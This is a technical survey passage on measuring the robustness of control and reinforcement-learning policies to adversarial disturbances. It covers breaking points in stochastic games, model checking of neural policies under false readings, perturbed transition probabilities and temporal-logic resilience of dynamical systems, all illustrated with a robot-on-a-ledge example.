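The objection about missing probabilities applies to the disturbances, but not necessarily to the rest of the task. Engineers may have measured how often a robot's wheels slip without knowing how often someone will bump into it. Grover and colleagues therefore assign no probabilities to the disturbances but allow the rest of the task to involve chance.

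Their model is a stochastic game with disturbances. It has a finite set of states, some belonging to the agent and some to an opponent, and each action leads to the next state with known probabilities. The agent's states also have disturbance actions, which have their own transition probabilities. The adversary chooses the opponent's moves and can also replace the agent's action with a disturbance action. Unlike the adversary in Tessler and colleagues' model, it decides when to do so. Without an opponent, the model is a Markov decision process with disturbances.

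Let $N$ be the number of disturbances in an episode. An adversary breaks a policy $\pi$ if the policy violates its specification against it. Grover and colleagues define two breaking points:

- The worst-case breaking point is the smallest $k$ for which some adversary breaks $\pi$ and, with probability 1, never uses more than $k$ disturbances in an episode.
- The expected breaking point is the lowest average $\mathbb{E}[N]$ with which an adversary can break $\pi$. Formally it is an infimum, so adversaries may only come arbitrarily close to it.

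The measure is the smallest number of disturbances that makes a policy fail, rather than the largest number it tolerates, because a largest number may not exist. For example, a policy may tolerate every average number of disturbances below 2.5 but fail at 2.5, and there is no largest number below 2.5.

### The breaking points of the two routes

With the same overrides as before, a disturbance at L makes the robot fall, one at B1 or B2 moves it to L, and none is possible at A. The robot must reach the goal with probability above 0.7. The table gives the lowest success probability that an adversary can cause, followed by the breaking points.

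| | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 0.90 | 0.9216 |
| At most one per episode | 0 | 0.864 |
| At most two per episode | 0 | 0 |
| Worst-case breaking point | 1 | 2 |
| Expected breaking point | 0.222 | 0.462 |

On the short route, one disturbance at L makes the robot fall. On the long route, an adversary with a single disturbance does best to wait until B2. The robot reaches B2 with probability 0.96 and then succeeds from the ledge with probability 0.90, so its overall probability of success is $0.96\times0.90=0.864$. A second disturbance, at L, makes it fall.

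The expected breaking points are below one because the adversary only has to bring the success probability down to 0.7, which it can do without ruining every episode. On the short route, it can disturb the robot in a fraction $x$ of episodes with $0.90(1-x)=0.7$, so $x\approx0.222$. The average also includes the other 78% of episodes, in which it does nothing, so it needs about 222 disturbances per thousand crossings.

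On the long route, the adversary should disturb in pairs, because moving the robot to the ledge does little damage unless a second disturbance follows. It should wait until B2, because the robot sometimes falls at B1 without being disturbed. If it attacks a fraction $x$ of the robots that reach B2, the success probability is $0.9216(1-x)$, which falls to 0.7 when $x\approx0.240$. The average number of disturbances is $2\times0.96\times0.240\approx0.462$.

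An adversary that chooses when to override the policy needs an average of 0.462 overrides per episode to break the long route, compared with about 0.82 when overrides occur with a fixed probability per step. The short route offers no choice of timing, so both kinds of adversary need 0.222.

The expected breaking point is never higher than the worst-case one, since an adversary that never uses more than $k$ disturbances uses at most $k$ on average. Which is more useful depends on what the designer knows. If a device physically cannot interfere more than once per crossing, the long route is sure to meet the requirement, because its worst-case breaking point is 2. If gusts disturb at most 0.3 steps per crossing on average, according to weather records, the requirement is also sure to be met, because the expected breaking point is 0.462. This holds even if some crossings have many gusts and they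 come at the worst possible times.

It is better to report the lowest success probability for each number of disturbances, as in the table, than a single breaking point. Grover and colleagues recommend the worst-case breaking point for guarantees because rare situations where a few disturbances are enough may not show up in an average, but they may not show up in the worst-case number either. Suppose a robot always succeeds when undisturbed. In a quarter of its episodes it passes through a fragile spot where one disturbance makes it fail, and in the rest it takes 100 disturbances. To make 30% of episodes fail, the adversary has to disrupt some of the sturdier ones, so the worst-case breaking point is 100. The expected one is $0.25\times1+0.05\times100=5.25$. A reader couldn't tell from either number that a single disturbance per episode lowers the success probability to 0.75.

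### Computing the expected breaking point

Once the policy is fixed, the adversary faces an ordinary Markov decision process, in which Grover and colleagues assign a cost of 1 to each disturbance and 0 to everything else. The expected breaking point is then the lowest expected cost of making the policy fail often enough. Computing it is a variant of the stochastic shortest path problem, the problem of finding the lowest expected cost of reaching a target.

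A linear program solves it. Let $Z$ be the set of failed states, such as the bottom of the ledge, and let $q$ be the success probability that the policy must exceed. For each state $s$ outside $Z$ and each action $a$ (the policy's own or a disturbance), let $x_{s,a}$ be the expected number of times that $a$ occurs in $s$. The program minimises

$$\sum_{s}\sum_{d\ \text{a disturbance}}x_{s,d}$$

subject to

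$$\sum_a x_{s,a}\le \mathbf{1}[s=s_0]+\sum_{s',a}x_{s',a}P(s',a,s)\quad\text{for every } s\notin Z,$$

$$\sum_{z\in Z}\sum_{s',a}x_{s',a}P(s',a,z)\ge 1-q.$$

The first constraint prevents the robot from leaving a state more often than it enters it, with one extra entry for the starting state $s_0$. The second requires enough failures. For the long route, the solution sets the expected number of disturbances to about 0.231 at B2 and 0.231 at L, a total of 0.462. The solution usually describes a randomised adversary, because the attack with the fewest expected disturbances causes exactly as many failures as the second constraint requires.

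Linear programs take polynomial time, so deciding whether a policy's expected breaking point reaches a given value is in the class P.

### One linear program per extra disturbance

The worst-case breaking point requires a limit on every single episode. Grover and colleagues raise the limit by one at a time. Let $f_i(s)$ be the highest probability of failure that an adversary can cause from state $s$ with at most $i$ disturbances. Without disturbances, $f_0$ is the policy's ordinary failure probability. For $i\ge1$,

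$$f_i(s)=\max\Big\{\sum_{s'}P(s,\pi(s),s')f_i(s'),\ \max_d\sum_{s'}P(s,d,s')f_{i-1}(s')\Big\}.$$

This is the remaining-budget construction, solved one layer at a time. Since $f_i$ appears on both sides of its equation and the policy may revisit states, each layer requires its own linear program, with the previous layer's values as constants. The breaking point is the smallest $i$ with $f_i(s_0)\ge1-q$.

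For the two routes the failure probabilities are:

| Place | $f_0$ | $f_1$ | $f_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 0.10 | 1 | 1 |
| B2 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 1 |
| B1 | 0.0784 | 0.136 | 1 |

If the adversary has one disturbance at B1 and uses it immediately, the failure probability is 0.10. Saving it for B2 raises this to $0.04+0.96\times0.10=0.136$, so the adversary waits. Keeping the success probability above 0.7 requires a failure probability below 0.3. The short route, which continues from L after its first move, exceeds this limit at $f_1$, and the long route exceeds it at $f_2$.

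In games without chance, a finite breaking point is always smaller than the number of states, but with chance it can be far larger. Suppose a robot stands on a platform and, if undisturbed, walks safely to its goal. A gust throws it off with probability 0.001 and otherwise keeps it where it is. This model has three states: the platform, the goal and the fall. After $k$ gusts the robot is still on the platform with probability $0.999^k$, which first drops to 0.7 or below at $k=357$. The worst-case breaking point is therefore 357, and the expected one is $0.3/0.001=300$.

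If the robot only has to succeed with a probability above zero, the worst-case breaking point is infinite, because no fixed number of gusts makes a fall certain. But an adversary that keeps sending gusts until the robot falls needs only 1,000 on average.

This can happen only if the required failure probability equals the highest any adversary can achieve. Grover and colleagues prove that, in this case, there is no need to try more disturbances than the model has disturbance transitions. An adversary that must achieve the highest failure probability gains nothing by using the same disturbance twice in an episode. If it can still achieve that probability after returning to the same state with fewer disturbances left, it didn't need the first use. So if that many disturbances are not enough, no larger finite number will be enough either.

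The running time is polynomial in the size of the model and the number of disturbances tried. That number can be very large compared with the model, as on the platform, so the method is not polynomial in general. Grover and colleagues place the problem in PSPACE, arguing that each linear program needs only the solution of the previous one. This argument fails if the breaking point is exponentially large, because even one exact solution can then need more than a polynomial amount of memory. On the platform, the exact failure probability after $k$ gusts has $3k$ decimal places. The memory problem makes no difference for breaking points of a practical size, say below a few hundred.

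### Policies that only endless disturbance can break

Some policies recover from any finite number of disturbances. Suppose a robot moves from X to Y and from Y to the goal, and a disturbance at Y sends it back to X. Once the disturbances stop, the robot reaches the goal within two steps. To keep it from the goal, the adversary must disturb it on every visit to Y indefinitely.

For such policies, Grover and colleagues measure how frequent the disturbances have to be, as the long-run ratio of disturbances to steps. In the example, the robot alternates between X and Y, so the adversary has to disturb half of all steps. If a disturbance sent the robot back to the start of a ten-step path, disturbing one step in ten would be enough. The required frequency is low when each disturbance undoes a lot of progress.

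The worst-case frequency breaking point is one half. The expected frequency breaking point is lower if the robot only has to succeed with probability above 0.7, because the adversary can leave 70% of episodes alone and disturb half the steps in the other 30%, which averages 0.15 of the steps. The adversary must decide at the start of each episode whether to attack and keep to that decision, because if it chose at random on every visit to Y, the robot would eventually get through.

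Both measures ignore paths that have probability zero. Suppose a disturbance at Y returns the robot to X with probability 0.9 and leaves it at Y with probability 0.1. The robot could stay at Y forever, with a disturbance at every step, but that path has probability zero, so the long-run frequency of disturbances is $10/19$, or about 0.53. The supplement to the paper uses an example with the same frequency to explain why the measures ignore such paths.

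Other policies are unbreakable. If no disturbance were possible at L, the adversary could never push the long route's success probability below 0.864, however often it interfered. To tell the cases apart for a policy that has to reach a goal, Grover and colleagues look for two kinds of place where the robot can remain forever without reaching it. In traps, such as the bottom of the ledge, it stays without further disturbance. In loops like the one between X and Y, the adversary has to keep disturbing it. For a requirement of 0.7, they compare the highest probabilities of ending up in these places with 0.3:

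- If the adversary can get the robot into a trap with probability at least 0.3, the expected breaking point is finite. The worst-case one is finite too, except in some borderline cases where the probability is exactly 0.3.
- If it cannot reach 0.3 even with traps and loops together, the policy is unbreakable.
- Otherwise it needs infinitely many disturbances, and the frequency measures how hard the policy is to break.

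If the policy only has to avoid bad states, one visit to a bad state is a failure, so the adversary never needs to sustain a loop.

To compute the frequency, one finds the lowest average number of disturbances per step that keeps the robot in each loop. For the worst-case measure, one then removes the loops in order, starting with the one that needs the most disturbances per step, until the adversary can no longer cause enough failures using the remaining loops. The last loop removed gives the breaking point. For the expected measure, one replaces each loop with a single state, where staying forever has a weight equal to that loop's frequency, and solves another shortest-path problem.

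Suppose chance takes the robot into a loop with disturbance frequency 0.5 in 25% of episodes, into a loop with disturbance frequency 0.1 in another 20%, and straight to the goal in the rest. To make 30% of episodes fail, the adversary needs both loops, so the worst-case frequency is 0.5. The average frequency can be as low as $0.2\times0.1+0.1\times0.5=0.07$ if the adversary uses the 0.1 loop whenever the robot enters it and the 0.5 loop in only 10% of all episodes.

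### Why the most resilient policy may have to count

A designer who can choose the policy wants the one with the highest breaking point. In the route example, this is the long route by either measure. In general, the best policy for the worst-case measure has to keep track of how many disturbances have occurred, as does the best policy under Mannor and colleagues' budget of deviations.

Suppose a robot first crosses a slope, where a disturbance makes it fall with probability 0.2 and otherwise only jolts it. It then chooses between a bridge and a tunnel. It always crosses the bridge safely unless a disturbance throws it off. Nothing can disturb it in the tunnel, but it gets through with probability only 0.8. As before, the robot must succeed with probability above 0.7.

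If the robot always takes the tunnel, one disturbance on the slope reduces its success probability to $0.8\times0.8=0.64$. If it always takes the bridge, one disturbance there makes it fail. Both policies have a breaking point of 1, and choosing between them at random with fixed probabilities doesn't help. But a robot that takes the bridge after a jolt, and the tunnel otherwise, succeeds with probability 0.8 against any adversary with one disturbance, and its breaking point is 2.

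Grover and colleagues prove that the policy needs no other memory. The adversary may have to count as well. On the platform, for example, it has to stop after 357 gusts to stay within its limit.

To count again, the agent must notice disturbances, so the robot on the slope can use its better policy only if it can detect the jolt. This is easy in a game without chance, where Neider and colleagues let the controller compare where the system went with where it was supposed to go. If the two match, any disturbance had no effect and the controller can ignore it.

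The expected breaking point has no fixed total of disturbances to count down from. Grover and colleagues find that the most resilient policies in this case need no memory but may have to randomise. The table summarises their methods and the complexity classes they give.

| Breaking point | Evaluating a given policy | Finding the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Expected, finite | One linear program (P) | Shortest-path problem in a two-player game |
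| Expected, frequency | Frequency of each loop, then a linear program (P) | The same, with each loop reduced to one state |
| Worst-case, finite | One linear program per disturbance (PSPACE) | One quadratic program per disturbance (PSPACE) |
| Worst-case, frequency | Removing loops one by one (P) | Removing loops one by one (NP) |

The available algorithms for shortest-path games only converge towards the solution, so they approximate the expected breaking point of the best policy. The quadratic programs for the worst case are harder than the linear ones because both sides now make choices. Grover and colleagues expect modern SAT solvers, programs that search for solutions to logical formulas, to handle them well. The paper and its supplement contain no experiments, so there is no evidence yet of how large a task the methods can handle.

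### Known probabilities and equal costs

All of these calculations need an explicit, finite model with known transition probabilities. Grover and colleagues note that this is the usual assumption in model checking and that one can estimate a model from data if none is available. But estimation errors matter more for a whole-number breaking point than for a probability. The long route succeeds with probability 0.864 after one disturbance, so its worst-case breaking point is 2 if the requirement is 0.86 and 1 if it is 0.87. Estimating the 0.90 at the ledge from 1,000 trials gives a standard error of about 0.01, which is enough to move the breaking point between 2 and 1. The expected breaking point changes gradually, from 0.128 to 0.108.

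They also count every disturbance equally. They argue that assigning precise weights takes detailed knowledge of the domain, and that equal weights suit problems such as routing in a network. But on the long route, nudging the robot from B2 onto the ledge may be much easier than pushing it off. If a push at L counts three times as much as a nudge, the adversary's lowest average weighted count rises from 0.222 to 0.667 on the short route and from 0.462 to 0.923 on the long one. The linear program for the expected breaking point would need only new weights in its sum, while the worst-case method would need one layer for each possible value of the remaining weighted count. Grover and colleagues leave unequal weights to future work, along with agents that cannot fully observe the state.

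## Checking a given policy and finding the largest disturbance it survives

A breaking point is a number of disturbances, so computing it requires a list of what each disturbance can do. Designers often know only how large a disturbance can be, such as a sensor error of up to one unit or a gust up to a certain strength. With a finite model of the task, they can compute how much such disturbances change the probability of success. For systems with continuous states, researchers have developed methods to find the largest disturbance under which the system still meets its specification.

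### Collecting the actions that false readings can trigger

Gross, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies via Model Checking*, check trained neural networks against false observations. Their states are lists of whole numbers, such as a taxi's position and fuel level. At every step the adversary may change one particular number by at most $\epsilon$. They explicitly build the MDP that this adversary faces:

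1. In the starting state, list every reading that the adversary could display. For one number there are at most $2\epsilon+1$.
2. Run the network on each of these readings and collect the actions it chooses, $\Omega(s)=\{\pi(\hat s):\hat s\in B(s)\}$.
3. Add every state that these actions can lead to, and treat each new state in the same way until no more appear.
4. Give the result to a model checker, a program that computes the probability that a model has some property. It finds the highest and lowest probability over all ways of choosing from the sets $\Omega(s)$.

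The property can describe the order and timing of events, such as running out of fuel while a passenger is on board. If $P$ is the property's probability without disturbance and $P^*$ is its worst-case probability under attack, the policy is $(\epsilon,\alpha)$-robust when $|P^*-P|\le\alpha$.

In the route example, a policy that takes the long route succeeds with probability 0.9216, and false readings can lower this to 0.90 at worst. The drop is about 0.02, so the policy is robust with a tolerance of $\alpha=0.05$ but not with $\alpha=0.01$.

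The method only runs the network on a finite list of readings, so it doesn't need to analyse the network's weights. The result is exact for the model, even against adaptive adversaries. Smoothing certificates require only simulated episodes, but they can be far below the true worst case.

Gross and colleagues trained networks with four layers of 512 neurons on several small tasks. They compared the exact worst case with two attacks that use the network's gradient to decide whether to raise or lower a reading. One attack changes the same single number as the exact method, and the other changes the whole observation. The table gives the increase in the probability of each bad outcome.

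| Outcome | Altered number | Exact worst case | Gradient attack, one number | Gradient attack, whole observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi drives around forever with a passenger | Job-finished flag, by 1 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Taxi runs out of fuel with a passenger | Fuel level, by 2 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Bankruptcy in a stock market | Selling price, by 1 | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Collision within 100 steps | Obstacle's position, by 1 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.87 |
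| Blackout within 100 steps | Non-renewable energy, by 1 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.98 |

In the first three rows, testing the policy only with the attack on the whole observation would have revealed no weakness. That attack confuses the taxi completely, but a taxi has to do some things right to pick up a passenger and then run out of fuel. In the last two rows, the same attack does slightly more damage than the exact worst case, which is possible because the exact method covers changes to only one number.

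Gross and colleagues also retrained the taxi policy against the gradient attack on the job-finished flag. The attack's effect on the first outcome fell from 0.19 to 0, but the same kind of attack on any other number now had an effect of 1. A designer therefore has to repeat the check for every number after retraining.

### Changing the transition probabilities

Oakley, Oprea and Tripakis (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Verification and Attack Synthesis in Stochastic Systems*, leave the policy's readings alone and let the adversary change the transition probabilities. Fixing a policy turns an MDP into a Markov chain $C$, in which each state has just one distribution over successors. For a property $\varphi$, such as reaching a goal while avoiding a hazard, the chain is adversarially robust if

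$$\Pr\nolimits_{C'}(\varphi)\ \ge\ \Pr\nolimits_{C}(\varphi)-\delta$$

for every chain $C'$ in a perturbation set. In their examples, this set contains the chains whose transition probabilities all lie within $\epsilon$ of the original ones. The designer specifies which states or transitions are vulnerable, and whether the adversary may create transitions that had probability zero.

Letting the adversary add transitions can push a policy below its required success probability, here 0.7. With $\epsilon=0.10$ and no new transitions, the worst-case success probabilities are 0.80 for the short route and 0.7396 for the long one, so both meet the requirement. If the adversary can also add a fall at A, where the original model has none, these probabilities are multiplied by 0.9. The short route still meets the requirement at 0.72, but the long one drops to about 0.67. Engineers who estimate a model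 from recorded runs may leave out such transitions because nobody has seen them happen.

A policy can satisfy a bound on the drop and still perform badly. One that succeeds 30% of the time undisturbed and 29% under attack is very robust by this definition and by that of Gross and colleagues. To check a policy against a required success probability, one sets $\delta$ to the undisturbed probability minus the required one, which is about 0.22 for the long route.

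Oakley and colleagues look for the worst chain with a numerical optimiser that adjusts the probabilities step by step. In one version, a model checker recomputes the probability of $\varphi$ after every adjustment. In the other, a program first derives a formula for that probability in terms of the vulnerable transitions, so the optimiser only has to evaluate the formula. They timed both versions on grids that a robot has to cross without entering one cell.

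| States | Vulnerable transitions | Recomputing each time | Deriving a formula first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | 0.35 s | 0.13 s |
| 25 | 10 | 2.4 s | 125 s |
| 25 | 20 | 4.9 s | Timed out |
| 100 | 5 | 12 s | 3.1 s |
| 100 | 10 | 24 s | 720 s |
| 100 | 20 | 68 s | Timed out |
| 225 | 5 | 59 s | Timed out |
| 225 | 20 | 290 s | Timed out |

The formula is worth deriving only for a handful of vulnerable transitions in a small model.

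On a 25-state grid, a robot originally reached the goal within 200 steps with probability above 0.95. An adversary that controlled five states and could add transitions and change probabilities by up to 0.3 reduced this to nearly zero. One that controlled three states and could not add transitions reduced it only to 0.85. The adversaries also controlled different numbers of states, so the gap can't be attributed to new transitions alone.

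The true drop may be larger than the one these attacks produce, because the probability of $\varphi$ is generally not convex in the perturbations and the optimiser can stop at a local minimum. However, the perturbation sets in these examples are rectangular, so the robust Bellman equation gives the exact worst case for reaching a goal without a deadline. With a deadline, it still gives a lower bound on the probability of success.

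### Why the models have to be small

Both methods build the model state by state. Gross and colleagues report that their exact check took 2 to 65 seconds, but they don't report the number of states. They name memory as the limit. False readings increase the number of actions the policy might take in each state, and so the number of states it can reach. The model under attack can therefore be much larger than the undisturbed one.

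Checking the policy takes more computation when the adversary can change several numbers at once. If it can raise or lower each of ten numbers by 1, or leave it unchanged, there are $3^{10}=59{,}049$ readings to try in every state. The MDP itself grows much less, because a taxi with six actions never has more than six choices in a state. Continuous readings cannot all be listed, so one needs bounds on the network's output over a whole region of readings.

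### The largest disturbance a continuous system tolerates

Saoud, Jagtap and Soudjani (2024), in *Temporal Logic Resilience for Dynamical Systems*, consider systems whose state $x$ is a list of real numbers that evolves as

$$x(k+1)=f(x(k))+d(k).$$

If the system has a controller, which is the control engineer's name for a policy, $f$ includes its response. The disturbance $d(k)$ can shift each number by at most $\epsilon$ at every step. For a specification $\psi$, the resilience of a starting state $x_0$ is

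$$g_\psi(x_0)=\sup\{\epsilon\ge0:\text{every trajectory from }x_0\text{ satisfies }\psi\},$$

or 0 if the system violates $\psi$ even without disturbance. The specification covers a limited number of steps and may require, for instance, that the state stay in a safe set throughout or be in a target set at step $N$. The definition involves no probabilities. It also covers adaptive adversaries, because anything such an adversary does produces one of the permitted sequences of disturbances.

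Suppose a robot walks along the middle of a ledge whose edges are 1 unit away on either side. At each step, its controller halves any sideways offset $y$ and the wind adds a push $d(k)$ of size at most $\epsilon$, so $y(k+1)=0.5\,y(k)+d(k)$. If the wind pushes at full strength in the same direction for three steps, the offset reaches $(1+0.5+0.25)\epsilon=1.75\epsilon$, so the robot stays on the ledge for those steps if $\epsilon$ is at most $1/1.75\approx0.57$. The offset never exceeds $2\epsilon$ however long the robot walks, so it always tolerates $\epsilon=0.5$. Without the correction, the offset could reach $10\epsilon$ after ten steps, and the robot would tolerate only $\epsilon=0.1$ over that period.

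Saoud and colleagues contrast this measure with the older measure of robustness in temporal logic, which is the distance between a trajectory and the nearest violation. The older measure doesn't account for how the system reacts to a push, so both robots score the same, since each walks 1 unit from the edge when undisturbed.

### Exact answers for linear systems

If $f(x)=Ax$ for a matrix $A$, the effects of the disturbances simply add up:

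$$x(N)=A^Nx_0+\sum_{j=0}^{N-1}A^j\,d(N-1-j).$$

Let the target be a region with flat sides, each given by an inequality $g\cdot x\le h$. The most harmful disturbance pushes every number by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction that moves the state towards that side. Its total effect is $\epsilon\sum_j\|gA^j\|_1$, where $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of absolute values. The largest tolerable disturbance for step $N$ is therefore

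$$\min_{\text{sides}}\ \frac{h-g\cdot A^Nx_0}{\sum_{j=0}^{N-1}\|gA^j\|_1},$$

provided that the undisturbed state is inside the target. The numerator is the undisturbed state's margin, and the denominator is the effect per unit of disturbance. Saoud and colleagues obtain the same quantity from a linear program, which also handles disturbance sets of other shapes.

In one of their examples,

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&-1\\-0.5&-0.2\end{pmatrix},$$

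and both coordinates must lie between −3.5 and 2.5 at the third step. From $(-4,6)$, the undisturbed system arrives at $(-3.184,\,0.112)$. The first coordinate has a margin of 0.316 above its lower limit. The first rows of the identity matrix, $A$ and $A^2$ have absolute sums of 1, 1.1 and 0.61, which add up to 2.71. The system tolerates $0.316/2.71\approx0.117$, since the other three sides allow more.

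If the system is linear and the specification is convex, meaning that any blend of two acceptable trajectories is also acceptable, checking the corners of a region of starting states covers the whole region. On the square from −4 to 6 in both coordinates, the worst corner is $(-4,6)$, so 0.117 applies to every starting state.

If a system has to meet two specifications, its resilience is the smaller of its resilience values for each one. If meeting either specification is enough, its resilience can be greater than both values. Saoud and colleagues give an example in which the undisturbed state lands on the shared edge of two target boxes. Any disturbance can push the state out of either box, so the resilience for each box is 0, but the state stays inside their union for disturbances up to 0.5.

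#### Choosing the controller as well

Ait Si, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Maximally Resilient Controllers under Temporal Logic Specifications*, choose the controller and maximise the radius, the largest tolerable $\epsilon$, at the same time. For a linear system $x(k+1)=Ax(k)+Bu(k)+d(k)$ with controller $u=\alpha_1x+\alpha_2$, the matrix $A+B\alpha_1$ replaces $A$, and the conditions on the radius become polynomial inequalities in $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$. The largest radius can be hard to find, but any controller that satisfies the inequalities for a given radius is guaranteed to tolerate disturbances up to that radius.

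On the ledge, the best controller cancels the whole offset at each step instead of half of it, so only the latest push matters and the robot tolerates $\epsilon=1$. This assumes the robot can sidestep up to 1 unit. If it can correct only 0.3 per step, a steady push slightly above 0.3 eventually takes it over the edge. The exact method applies only to controllers without such limits. For limited or nonlinear controllers, Ait Si and colleagues use randomly sampled disturbances.

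### Safe estimates and unsafe ones

For most nonlinear systems, nobody can compute the set of reachable states exactly. An over-approximation is a larger set that is easier to compute and contains every reachable state. If every state in this larger set is safe, the system is safe. If some are unsafe, the check is inconclusive, because the system may be unable to reach them. A disturbance radius found this way can therefore be too small but not too large.

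In the ledge example, a program can underestimate the disturbance the controller survives if it records only the range of possible offsets and the range of possible corrections. For offsets between −1 and 1, the corrections lie between −0.5 and 0.5. Adding the ranges gives offsets between −1.5 and 1.5, but the true range is −0.5 to 0.5 because the controller always pushes back towards the middle. Over three steps the computed range grows to $4.75\epsilon$ on each side, so the program certifies only $\epsilon\approx0.21$ instead of 0.57. The same thing happens when a program bounds a neural-network controller's output separately from the state. Methods that track how the output depends on the state underestimate the tolerable disturbance by less.

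Saoud and colleagues tried two methods for nonlinear systems on a car that follows another and must be within a certain range of distances and speeds after four steps. The first method replaced the nonlinear equations with linear bounds and gave a radius of 0.0042. The second used a solver to search for a sequence of disturbances of size $\epsilon$ that violates the specification, and repeated the search for different values of $\epsilon$. It gave a radius of 0.0121, nearly three times as large. The linear method needs a condition on signs that their theorem omits. For example, if the slope of $f$ is between 0.4 and 0.6 and $f(0)=0$, then $f(x)$ is at least $0.4x$ for positive $x$ but can be lower for negative $x$.

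Sampling has the opposite weakness, because random disturbances rarely include the worst one. Consider the robot that doesn't correct its offset and walks ten steps. In 1,000 simulated sequences of random pushes, the largest total push is typically about $6\epsilon$, which suggests that the robot tolerates an $\epsilon$ of about 0.17. But ten full pushes in the same direction knock it off at any $\epsilon$ above 0.10. Sampling can guarantee only that another random sequence from the same distribution will probably do no harm, so the guarantee doesn't cover an adversary. Saoud and colleagues used sampling for a motor that had to reach a target within three steps, and some of their 1,000 test trajectories missed it even though the disturbances stayed within the computed radius.

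### Continuous time and nonlinear systems

Das, Monir and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-Time Systems*, compute a lower bound on the radius when disturbances act continuously. For the linear system $\dot x=Ax+d$, where $\dot x$ is the rate of change of $x$, the deviation from the undisturbed trajectory at time $t$ is

$$\int_0^t e^{A(t-s)}\,d(s)\,ds.$$

The factor $e^{A(t-s)}$ describes how a push at time $s$ has grown or faded by time $t$. They write $A=PJP^{-1}$, where $J$ is the Jordan form, which separates the system into parts that each grow or decay at a single rate. Keeping only the real parts of these rates gives a matrix $J_R$, and the deviation of each coordinate is at most the corresponding entry of

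$$|P|\,J_R^{-1}\big(e^{J_Rt}-I\big)\,|P^{-1}|\,\boldsymbol\epsilon,$$

where $\boldsymbol\epsilon$ is a list with $\epsilon$ in every position and the bars denote absolute values of entries. These limits form an envelope around the undisturbed trajectory. If the state has to stay inside a box, one increases $\epsilon$ until the envelope touches the box.

An older method takes absolute values throughout, which turns decay into growth. Suppose the robot's offset on the ledge follows $\dot y=-y+d$. The new envelope has width $(1-e^{-t})\epsilon$, which is exact in this case and never exceeds $\epsilon$, so the robot tolerates disturbances up to 1. The older envelope is also valid, but its width is $(e^t-1)\epsilon$, or about $22{,}000\epsilon$ after ten seconds, so it certifies disturbances only up to 0.000045, which is too small to be useful.

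Das and colleagues' proof does not support their claim that the result holds for every specification in signal temporal logic, a language for requirements on continuous signals. For requirements other than staying in a box, they check only the trajectories obtained by scaling the envelope, but a disturbance that changes direction can produce others. Suppose the robot must be no more than 0.1 to the left of the middle after one second, or no more than 0.1 to the right of it after two. Every scaled envelope stays on one side throughout, so it satisfies at least one of these conditions, which would make the radius infinite. But a gust that pushes the robot just over 0.1 to the left and then pushes it right violates both conditions once $\epsilon$ exceeds about 0.22.

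#### The local extension to nonlinear systems

For a nonlinear system $\dot x=f(x)+d$, Das and colleagues replace $f$ with its linear approximation around an equilibrium $x_e$, a state in which the undisturbed system would remain. Within a chosen region, the error of this approximation is at most

$$\bar\delta=\tfrac12L_H\max\|x-x_e\|^2,$$

where $L_H$ bounds the second derivatives of $f$. They treat the error as an additional disturbance and subtract it, so the nonlinear system tolerates at least the linear system's radius minus $\bar\delta$. The result is valid only as long as trajectories stay in the region.

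Suppose the robot's offset follows $\dot y=-y+0.1y^2+d$. On a ledge with edges 1 unit from the middle, the linear radius is 1 and $\bar\delta$ is 0.1, so the method guarantees a tolerance of 0.9, which is also the true value for a long walk. If the edges are 10 units away, the linear radius and $\bar\delta$ are both 10, so the method guarantees nothing, although the robot in fact tolerates 2.5. The method does guarantee 2.5 if the robot is required to stay in a smaller region, within 5 units of the middle, where the linear radius is 5 and $\bar\delta$ is 2.5.

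In a traffic example, Das and colleagues calculated that a car could avoid a fire truck at a crossing despite errors of up to 2.09 m/s in its speed. In a simulation with an error of 3 m/s, the vehicles collided. Das and colleagues used a linear approximation of the car's motion and mention no correction for the approximation error, so 2.09 m/s is an estimate, not a proven lower bound.

### Splitting a large system into parts

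One way to handle larger systems is to analyse the parts separately and treat their influence on each other as disturbance. *Computation of Feasible Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Monir, Ait Si and colleagues, 2025) first computes how much disturbance one subsystem tolerates. It then requires the neighbouring subsystem to stay within a range that causes no more than that, recomputes how much disturbance the neighbour tolerates under this stricter requirement, and passes the result back to the first subsystem. If the results stop changing, each subsystem meets its specification as long as the other stays within its required range.

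With two subsystems, the process finds the largest permissible disturbance limits of this form. With more than two, the designer has to decide how to divide each subsystem's tolerance among its neighbours, and a poor division makes the limits stricter than necessary. Monir and colleagues applied the method to a simulated power grid with five units whose voltages had to be within 10% of 450 volts at the fifteenth step. The computed tolerances ranged from 24.73 for the most sensitive unit to 75.66 for the least sensitive.

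## How the guarantees compare and when one can be turned into another

The table compares the main models. "Exact" means exact for the model, which may itself be wrong.

| Model | Where the adversary acts | Limit | Failure | Output | Knowledge required | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangular robust MDP | Transitions | Uncertainty set, renewed every step | Lost return | Robust value, best policy | Nominal model and set | Exact, or as close as desired |
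| Budgeted deviations | Transitions, rewards | Number per episode | Lost return | Robust value for each budget, best policy | Nominal model and alternatives | Exact if both sides see the deviations |
| State-adversarial MDP with neural networks | Observations | Size per step | Lost return | Score under attack | Simulator | Measurement |
| Model checking with false readings | Observations | Size per step | Change in a probability | Worst-case probability | Finite model | Exact |
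| Action overrides | Actions | Probability per step | Lost return | Robust value, best policy | Model or simulator | Exact with a known model, measurement for neural networks |
| Policy smoothing | Observations | Total size per episode | Lost return or success probability | Certificate | Simulated episodes | Proved bound at a stated confidence |
| Breaking points | Actions | Number, average number or frequency | Violated specification | Breaking point | Finite model and each disturbance's effect | Exact when evaluating a policy |
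| Temporal logic resilience | State after each transition | Size per step | Any violating trajectory | Largest tolerable size | Equations of motion | Exact for linear systems, a bound or an estimate otherwise |

Exact results require a finite model or linear equations. Policy smoothing assumes much less, but its bound must hold even for the worst task on which the policy has the same undisturbed performance.

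### The two routes under each adversary

The next table lists the success probabilities of the two routes. The last column gives the disturbance strength at which each route no longer meets the requirement to succeed with probability above 0.7.

| Adversary | Short route | Long route | Requirement fails at (short; long) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.9216 | |
| Adds 0.10 to the probability of a fall at every risky step | 0.80 | 0.7396 | 0.20; 0.123 |
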